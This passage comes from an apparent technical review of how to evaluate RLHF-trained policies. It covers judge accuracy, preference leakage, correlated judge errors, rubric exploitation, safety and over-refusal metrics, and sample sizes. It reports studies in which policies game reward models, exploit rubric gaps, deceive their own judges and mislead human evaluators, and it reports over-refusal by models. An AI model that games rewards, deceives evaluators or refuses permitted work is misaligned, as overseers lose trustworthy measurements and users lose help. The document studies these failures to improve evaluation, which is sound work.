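Raychev and colleagues found that the more accurate type of judge often produced the worse policy when used for training. At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached the higher gold rating. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight comparisons and exceeded the statistical uncertainty in five. The two types of judge were also trained by different methods, GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show that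 reasoning caused the difference.

Further training could make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. One reasoning judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two generative reward models with almost the same benchmark scores. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9 and RRM-32B scored 88.5, and on two other benchmarks they were within a point of each other. The team used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, and the training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

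The researchers suspect that RRM-32B often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. In an example of this error, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the judge compares a sympathetic reply with a clinical one. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply but cites its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained against such a judge can earn reward by adding bullet points.

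Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On RewardBench 2, it marked the reasons wrong in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two models differ in other ways and the reason a model writes may not be what produced its verdict.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily produce better policies. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by producing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

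A benchmark score is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models and for choosing one for best-of-n, but it cannot establish that a reward model's scores are reliable after a policy has trained against it.

Better tests of reward models may predict training results more reliably. Wen and colleagues got stronger correlations by ranking five answers to each prompt instead of comparing two. For PPO, it also helped to test whether the reward model could tell excellent answers from average ones, a distinction it has to make late in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models fit individual users' preferences, reports a higher correlation with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks achieve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some are harmless in training and a few help.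 Its measures, which give more weight to harmful mistakes, usually predicted results better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### When the gold model is wrong

The gold model is also a learned reward model, so it can make mistakes on new kinds of answers just as a proxy can. In the sponge riddle, for example, the answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 began by calling a pothole "a structural vulnerability". The gold model gave this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, so the experiment counted the pothole answer as better.

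The story experiment has a similar weakness. One 4-billion-parameter policy was trained by a judge of the same size that answered immediately. At the point in training that the gold model rated highest, 94% of this policy's stories began with the same line. Readers who saw more than one of these stories would probably object, but the gold model cannot detect the repetition because it compares stories one pair at a time.

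The gold model in that study and the judges that came out ahead all answered without reasoning and came from the Qwen3 family, so they may share preferences that readers don't. To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It chose the story from the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge in 17 of 40 pairs (42.5%) in one setting and 25 of 40 (62.5%) in the other. The gold ratings imply win rates of about 69% and 82%, so the larger model's choices show a smaller advantage, if any. The check is inconclusive because the sample is small and the larger model had different instructions.

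These weaknesses affect the measured speeds more than the basic finding that the training reward can keep rising after the reference score has stalled or fallen. Every study found this, whether the grader was a gold model of 6 to 70 billion parameters or GPT-4. But the KL divergence or training step at which it happened depends on the experiment's models and data, so a developer can't apply it to another run.

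The design probably also understates the problem. When the gold model supplies the labels, the proxy only has to imitate the grader. But human labels can differ from what people want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues name this as the main thing their experiment leaves out. A gold score also would not reveal a policy that had learned to exploit errors in the gold model as well as the proxy.

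## When is a second judge independent enough?

A second judge can correct the training reward only where the two make different mistakes. In the best-of-16 example, the training reward showed a gain of 2.50 when the true gain was 1.25. A judge whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the reward's would show 1.95, and one with a correlation of 0.07 would show 1.34. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured both correlations among real judges, the higher between leading models from three companies and the lower between leading models and small open-weight ones.

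A judge can share errors with the training reward if it is the same model, learned from the same labels, belongs to the same model family, or applies the same rubric. Human evaluators can also have the same blind spots as the people who labelled the training data.

### The same model, or the same labels

When the judge that trained a policy also grades it, the evaluation has the same errors as the training reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained policies against judges that scored answers from 0 to 9. When the judges scored without reasoning first, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge on test prompts, while a separate judge's scores for the same policies fell.

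Training a new reward model on the old labels removes less of this error than it might seem to. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" reward model and a unified cost model on equal shares of each round's preference data, and used them only for evaluation. On test data, the unified reward model ranked 73.95% of pairs correctly, and the unified cost model classified 85.83% of answers correctly as safe or harmful. The two models' scores split the starting model's answers almost evenly between safe and harmful. The first round of training moved the answers towards lower cost, and the third moved them towards higher reward while most stayed safe.

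The unified models can correct for a quirk in one round's reward model, but they learned from the same crowdworkers' choices. If the crowdworkers tended to rate confident answers as more helpful, the training reward models and the unified models would all learn that preference.

The team therefore also asked GPT-4 and human evaluators to compare the policies. The table gives the final policy's lead over the starting model in Elo points and the win rate each lead implies.

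| Evaluator | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +245 (80%) | +268 (82%) |
| People | +364 (89%) | +238 (80%) |

GPT-4 had labelled none of the preference data, so its verdict is better evidence of improvement than the unified models' scores. Dai and colleagues call the GPT-4 and human results almost consistent. They agree in direction, but the human evaluators found a helpfulness gain 119 points larger than GPT-4 did. The evaluators may have shared tastes with the people who labelled the training data, or GPT-4 may have missed real improvements. The results don't show which explanation is correct. The project's own crowdworkers also judged how many answers were harmful, so any gap in their idea of harm would affect both the training and the measured rate of harmful answers.

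### Preference leakage within a family

A judge may favour a policy because the policy learned from a model related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate student model on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the students against each other on two public benchmarks.

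For each student, the team calculated how far its own teacher's verdict lay above the average of two judges:

leakage = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% higher than that, so the leakage for that student is 20%. The leakage score for a pair of judges is the average over their two students.

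With Mistral-7B students, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relationship between judge and data writer | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Related judges don't always show this bias. For the pair of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with another, even though each judge was grading its own student.

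All the scores in the table come from students trained to imitate a teacher's text, whereas in RLHF the judge usually supplies preferences. When the team trained students with DPO on each judge's preferences, the score fell to 5.2%. That is reassuring for a single pass over fixed pairs, but the study did not test reinforcement learning, which gives a policy many more chances to find outputs that a judge scores highly.

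The bias seems to depend partly on style. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, but the judges identified their own students' answers no better than chance, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer would not expose the bias.

The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it can't show which judge is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would make the same mistake itself. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider or family. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

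### Judges from different companies

Choosing a judge from another company reduces family bias, but it doesn't make the judge's errors independent. Hossain and colleagues compared several groups of judges on 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. The fourth column shows how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as each group.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
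|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three judges from different companies shared more of their errors than the three Gemini models did. Adding small open-weight models made the group's errors more varied, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, the mixed group had the most accurate majority vote, at 71.3%.

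Some of the shared errors may be wrong labels in the benchmark. When judges are right 92% of the time, a few wrong labels would make them all appear to fail on the same pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but wrong labels could matter more for judges that make few mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reduced this problem by using questions that 100 people had answered. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine disagreed with the human majority 51 times, whereas independent judges would have done so less than once. The panel scored 72.0% on that set, and its best member scored 71.8%. More elaborate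 ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

These studies used fixed questions. Evaluating a trained policy is a harder test, because the second judge needs to be right about the answers that the training judge overrates.

### The same rubric

Judges that apply the same rubric share a source of error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, Jev. All the judges may have read the rubrics too literally, or the rubrics may have left out conventions that the human raters followed. The data could not distinguish these causes from others.

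In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tried to separate a judge's errors from a rubric's omissions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policies with the same rubrics.

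Every 25 training steps, the team listed the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not at the previous check. The **exploitation rate** is the share of these newly met criteria, by rubric weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly met criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 3, the rate is 30%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
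|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more common or because real gains run out. Both seem to have happened under the weak judge. In medicine, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The number of false credits also grew. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise in the rate, so a larger policy did not solve the problem.

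The team sorted 53,447 false credits by type. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In 34.6%, it credited something that the answer only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong judge, but in almost the same proportions. The panel may make some of these errors too.

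The panel was no more accurate than the strong training judge on a separate set of answers graded by medical and science experts. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with the experts, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The panel's advantage was that no policy had been optimised against it.

HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader, provided a further check on the medical policies. The starting model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. A developer who followed only the weak judge's score would have trained for too long.

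**A diagnostic without a judge.** Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

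Suppose the per-token averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, a gap of −0.30. If training raises the first average to −0.65 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.15. Even without seeing the rubric, the policy is now more likely to write the answers it would write if it saw the rubric.

This works only if the answers written with the rubric stay good throughout training. The team checked this in the two runs with the weak judge, and the answers did stay good. In medicine, for example, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, about twice the policy's highest score without the rubric.

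The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the weak judges' scores kept rising until about the end. A developer could therefore use this diagnostic to decide when to stop training without running a panel. It avoids the judge's errors, but it still relies on the rubric to define a good answer.

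To test the rubric, the team asked the three panel models to compare the starting model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
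|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges were the same in both tests, so the difference came from their grading criteria. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims.

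The comparison without the rubric was not neutral either, because its instructions asked for a separate rating of conciseness and told the judges to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The result also varied with the prompts: on HealthBench questions, a majority of the judges preferred the starting model in about 57% of the comparisons that had a clear winner under both methods. The experiment shows that a strong judge and a separate panel can both miss what a rubric leaves out. How much quality fell is less certain, especially because the team trained only one policy in each setting.

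### When a policy deceives a judge it never trained against

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, found a more serious failure. They followed the gold-model design, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They used its scores for about 164,000 answers to train smaller judges based on Qwen3, then used those judges to reward the policies.

With training judges that scored immediately, the gold score eventually fell, and larger judges only delayed the fall. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose too, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. This would count as a success by the standards of earlier gold-model experiments.

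The researchers then read the answers and found that the policy had learned to earn high scores by deceiving its judges instead of doing what users asked. They inspected more than 100 answers from one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and all of them did this. Changing the gold judge's instructions to guard against it did not help.

The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts that compares answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs, scored 86.2% on them.

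Neither the gold judge nor GPT-4.1 scored the policies during training, but the smaller judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. When the team left out that step, the policies could no longer earn high scores from the gold judge, although the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with it almost as often as before. A judge trained to imitate another judge's reasoning may therefore give policies detailed information about the other judge's weaknesses.

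The study shows that a new benchmark and a new grading format are not enough to catch the deception. The gold judge and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI, so the study leaves open whether a judge from another company would have caught it.

Judges may also share ordinary biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever an answer praised itself. The policy trained with this bonus scored lower than one trained without it on an instruction-following test (23.7 against 33.3), but slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge has a similar bias. The evidence is slight, because the same bonus lowered the Arena-Hard score when they trained on medical prompts.

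### People with the same weaknesses

Human evaluators would have noticed the problem with the Llama policy's answers immediately. They are less reliable at judging answers that are wrong but plausible, and a reward model trained on human choices can teach a policy to produce such answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it.

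For the reading task, the team used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the team rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
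|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so the higher approval came mostly from errors that evaluators missed. In programming, they missed more errors even though they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's answers and wrote slightly more tests. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed those tests. In the reading task, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers.

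In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found that the reading task's reward models never received the passage. The policy received only its opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The policy could therefore rarely learn the right answer, and the reward models could not identify it, so training rewarded little besides persuasive writing.

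Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer Llama model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, for which the original code had also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They dispute the evidence from this experiment but accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

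The original human results are still relevant to evaluation because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the policy was trained, even though they had information that the reward models lacked. They had three minutes, which was not long enough to check an argument against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Hiring people who labelled none of the training data, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, avoids the individual labellers' habits, but it does not help if the new evaluators have too little time to find the same errors.

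### What a different judge can rule out

The table lists the errors that each kind of evaluation can expose and those it may repeat.

| Evaluation | Can expose | May repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward on new prompts | Memorised answers | Every error in the reward |
| New reward model, old labels | Quirks of one reward model | Mistakes in the labels |
| Judge from another family, same rubric | Errors particular to the training judge | Gaps in the rubric and misreadings that judges share |
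| Strong judges without the rubric | Gaps in the rubric | Weaknesses that language models share |
| People with limited time | Obvious failures that LLM judges accept | Wrong answers that look right |

A second judge is more useful for challenging a claimed improvement than for confirming one. If its score falls while the training reward rises, at least one of them is wrong about the policy's new answers, and the developer knows to examine those answers. The panel's disagreement with GPT-4o-mini was valuable for this reason, although the panel was also fallible. If both scores rise, the policy may have improved, or it may have found answers that both judges overrate, as the Meta and Yale policies did.

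Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that every judge shares, so adding more judges is not enough. Finding such an error requires an outside check. Wen and colleagues had an answer key for the reading questions and a full set of tests for the programs, so they could measure how often people accepted wrong answers.

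## How should a policy trained on several rewards be evaluated?

Most requests for help or advice have no answer key, so a developer has to combine several imperfect tests that differ in what they measure, how much they cost and how they fail.

### Blind comparisons by people

In a blind comparison, a person reads a prompt and two answers, one from the trained policy and one from a baseline such as the starting model, without knowing which is which. The policy's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer. It is the most direct measure of whether people find the policy's answers better.

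In their blind test of rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues shuffled the answers and asked evaluators to label the type of response each prompt called for and the type each answer was. Comparing the two labels can show that the policy refused a request it should have answered, even when the refusal is polite and well written.

The main drawback of human evaluation is the time it takes. At five minutes each, 400 comparisons take about 33 hours, and checking medical advice or a program takes longer. Hurried evaluators accept wrong answers that look right, and evaluators with similar backgrounds can miss the same problem. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators preferred answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

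### Judge panels kept out of training

LLM judges can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but a judge that supplied the training reward should not also measure the result. In *MedAD-R1*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the two roles apart when they trained small models to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. During training, the medical model MedGemma-4B scored each policy's written reasoning on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the image supported it.

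Three other models then judged the policy: GLM-4.6V-Flash, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each judge read the question, the options and the policy's reasoning, but saw neither the image nor the policy's answer. It inferred which option the reasoning supported. The reasoning counted as consistent if the option that most judges chose matched the policy's answer.

| Training | Correct answers | Consistent reasoning |
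|---|---|---|
| Imitation of example answers | 90.89% | 94.35% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers | 92.76% | 93.71% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers and sound reasoning | 95.12% | 97.26% |

The separate panel makes it less likely that the policy only learned to produce outputs that MedGemma-4B scores highly. But the policy and one of the judges both come from the Qwen family. The judges also weren't given the image, so they would have accepted an invented finding that supported the answer. In a second test the panel was given the image, but it applied the same five criteria as the training reward.

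The team also compared MedGemma-4B's scores with human labels. They refined its instructions on 2,000 examples, then tested them once on another 1,000. Agreement was 96.34%, compared with 83.90% for the original instructions. All the examples came from a policy that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the figure may not hold for answers the policy gave after that training.

### Tests with checkable answers

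A program can often check answers to mathematics, programming and factual questions. These tests take little effort to run and don't depend on a judge's taste. For a policy trained on helpfulness and safety, they mainly show whether training has damaged other abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, OpenAI's policy trained only for helpfulness scored 75.9%, and the one trained with rule-based rewards scored 74.4%. Each score has a standard error of almost a point, so the difference could be noise.

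Older tests no longer separate the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several models now score above 90% on MMLU, and that developers of recent models often leave it out of their reports. A small team's model may score low enough for MMLU to remain useful.

Refusals can also distort the score. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, declined many science questions and passed them to an older model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluator Vals AI therefore published two sets of scores, one including the older model's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. A report should give a policy's score both on all questions and on those it attempted. If a policy refuses 100 of 1,000 questions and answers 720 correctly, these scores are 72% and 80%.

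### Safety tests that count both errors

A safety test needs harmful prompts and harmless ones that look suspicious. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the policy refuses.

Combining the two rates into one score can hide the fact that a policy is useless. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents stop before actions they should not take. An agent that always stops scores 47.2% and one that always proceeds scores 52.8%, though neither exercises any judgement. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses Youden's J, which is the refusal rate on riskier prompts minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. Any policy that ignores the prompt scores zero on average. But a policy that refuses 95% of riskier prompts and 10% of harmless ones gets the same J, 0.85, as one that refuses 85% and 0%, so J can't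 replace the separate rates.

The two errors also need different graders. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier cannot detect over-refusal, because it correctly marks refusals as safe. A policy can also fail to comply without refusing, so *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) labels refusal and harm separately.

Harmful compliance is harder to grade than over-refusal. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models with two LLM judges. The over-refusal rates the judges assigned had a correlation of 0.990, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mostly about answers that gave partial help or opened with a warning, so a team with little time for human review should spend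 it on those answers.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusing harmless prompts and answering harmful ones are almost unrelated errors, because their correlation across models was −0.032. That result depends heavily on one model, Airavata, which refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. Without it, the correlation in their OR-Bench results is about −0.38, which suggests some trade-off. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a much stronger trade-off, with a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. The studies used different models and prompts, but in either case a developer has to measure both errors, since neither rate reliably predicts the other.

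The XSTest benchmark, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, is still commonly used. OR-Bench has a much larger collection of harmless prompts that look suspicious, along with some harmful ones. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two newer tests, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, which pair harmful prompts with harmless ones.

Many of these tests have become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models on ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated, meaning most models score near the maximum. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, kept XSTest and OR-Bench but dropped WildGuard's over-refusal test because it was saturated. *SSP-Bench* compared existing tests with newly generated prompts and found that OR-Bench scores closely tracked over-refusal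 on the new prompts, but XSTest scores did not. XSTest is still an easy way to catch a badly over-cautious policy, but a good score on it is weak evidence that a policy does not over-refuse.

Large developers now rely partly on private tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations based on real use because the company's earlier tests had become relatively saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmful and harmless prompts in seven languages.

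| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no system prompt | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Fable 5.1, no system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| Opus 5, on claude.ai | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1, on claude.ai | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Fable 5.1 refused less than Opus 5 but gave more harmful responses. On claude.ai, where both models had a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did better on both measures. A team should test the policy both with and without the system prompt it will have in deployment.

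### People who try to break the policy

Unlike fixed prompts, human testers can adapt to the policy's answers. Their work shows whether a determined person can cause a serious failure, but not how often ordinary users will. It is expensive and depends on the testers' skill. One outside company spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards against misuse in hacking, and did not find a method that worked across tasks. That result is reassuring only about attacks of similar skill and effort.

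Automated attackers can extend this testing. OpenAI generated half the prompts in its fixed tests with an attacker model that had not supplied training data, which checks whether the defences work against unfamiliar attacks. For attackers that adapt over a conversation, the company counts the model as passing only if it stays safe across every attempt. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of eliciting an unsafe answer, the model stays safe through 100 attempts only about 37% of the time, which an average of 99% safe answers would not show.

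### How to report several objectives

An evaluation should report each objective separately, because a weighted sum can rise while one of its parts falls. It should also report the worst category. A policy that is safe on 99.2% of prompts in each of 15 categories and on 80% in the sixteenth still averages 98%. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Airavata complied with 4.22% of harmful prompts about social groups overall, but with 8.99% of those about mental disability.

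The severity of failures also matters, because a failure rate counts a mildly inappropriate joke and usable instructions for violence equally. OpenAI reported the severity of GPT-5's remaining failures separately. Results also vary between training runs, so a team that can do several runs should report the worst as well as the average. A team that can do only one can at least average several late checkpoints (saved versions of the policy), as Mu and colleagues did with five, instead of reporting the best.

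Training often makes answers longer, so an evaluation should also compare policies at the same average length, as *ODIN* does. Suppose policy A wins 60% of its comparisons with answers averaging 400 tokens, and policy B wins 57% with answers averaging 300. If an earlier checkpoint of A averages 300 tokens and wins 54%, B has the higher win rate at that length. The evaluation should still include the unmatched result, because some of A's extra length may be useful detail.

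The scale also needs checking. *ODIN*'s "win score" is

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons

With 200 wins, 160 losses and 40 ties, the win score is 60. The ordinary win rate, which counts each tie as half a win, is 55%.

Two rewards can also look different because the policy trained on one has moved further from the starting model. A team can control for this by saving checkpoints from both runs, estimating each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model on the same prompts, and comparing checkpoints with similar values (matched KL). The better reward is the one whose checkpoints then score higher with a separate evaluator.

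Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the initial model only makes sense within one training algorithm, because PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. It also doesn't show which policy a developer should release, since one reward may stay reliable at a KL divergence where the other fails. For that decision, the report should compare the checkpoint from each run that the developer would release.

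### How many comparisons are enough?

For a win rate p on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

A win rate of 55% on 400 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 50.1% to 59.9%, which barely excludes a tie. If the true win rate is 55%, a test of that size would exclude a tie only about half the time, so a team that expects that rate should plan for more pairs. The table gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of excluding a tie.

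| True win rate | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |

Using more prompts is usually better than collecting more judgements on each one. In Jordan's experiment, most of the variation in the measured effects came from real differences between prompts, so repeating the same prompts added little precision. One comparison on each of 400 prompts will generally give more information about the policy than four comparisons on each of 100.

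The simple formula fails for very rare errors. If a policy gives no harmful answers to XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. *RefusalBench* uses Wilson intervals, which remain reliable near 0% and 100%. Here the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 1.9%.

### Choosing a policy is also optimisation

Developers often save many checkpoints and keep the one that a separate judge scores highest. The judge's errors then influence which checkpoint they keep, even though the judge never supplied a reward. Suppose eight checkpoints are exactly as good as the baseline, and the judge compares each one with the baseline on 400 prompts. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the eight measured win rates averages about 53.6%, although every checkpoint's true win rate is 50%.

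The same thing happens when a team chooses reward weights, judge instructions or a stopping point. *MedAD-R1* compares four sets of reward weights and reports the best of the four accuracies, 95.12%, as its main result. If the team used this comparison to choose the weights, that result is too high, though probably only slightly, because the test has 52,025 questions. The accuracy on five outside datasets, 90.09%, is a cleaner final measure if the team didn't use those datasets to choose the weights.

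New prompts remove the effect of sampling luck but not the judge's consistent mistakes, so the final test needs both new prompts and a different evaluator. The team runs this test only once, after choosing the policy. If the policy fails and the team uses the results to improve it, those prompts become part of selection, so the next policy needs a new set of unused prompts.

### A protocol for a small team

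Suppose a small team wants to train a model to be helpful and safe. The team has preference data for 12,000 prompts: 8,000 ordinary requests, 2,000 harmful ones and 2,000 harmless ones that look suspicious. Each prompt has two answers, a helpfulness comparison, a harmlessness comparison and safety labels.

The team divides the data by prompt before training anything and keeps near-duplicate prompts in the same split. Otherwise, a reworded training prompt could appear in the final test.

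| Part | Ordinary | Harmful | Suspicious but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the reward and cost models | 6,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Test the reward and cost models | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Choose weights and checkpoints | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Sealed final test | 800 | 400 | 400 |

The policy can train on the first group's prompts or on others that don't overlap with the last two groups. The second group shows whether the reward and cost models are good enough to use.

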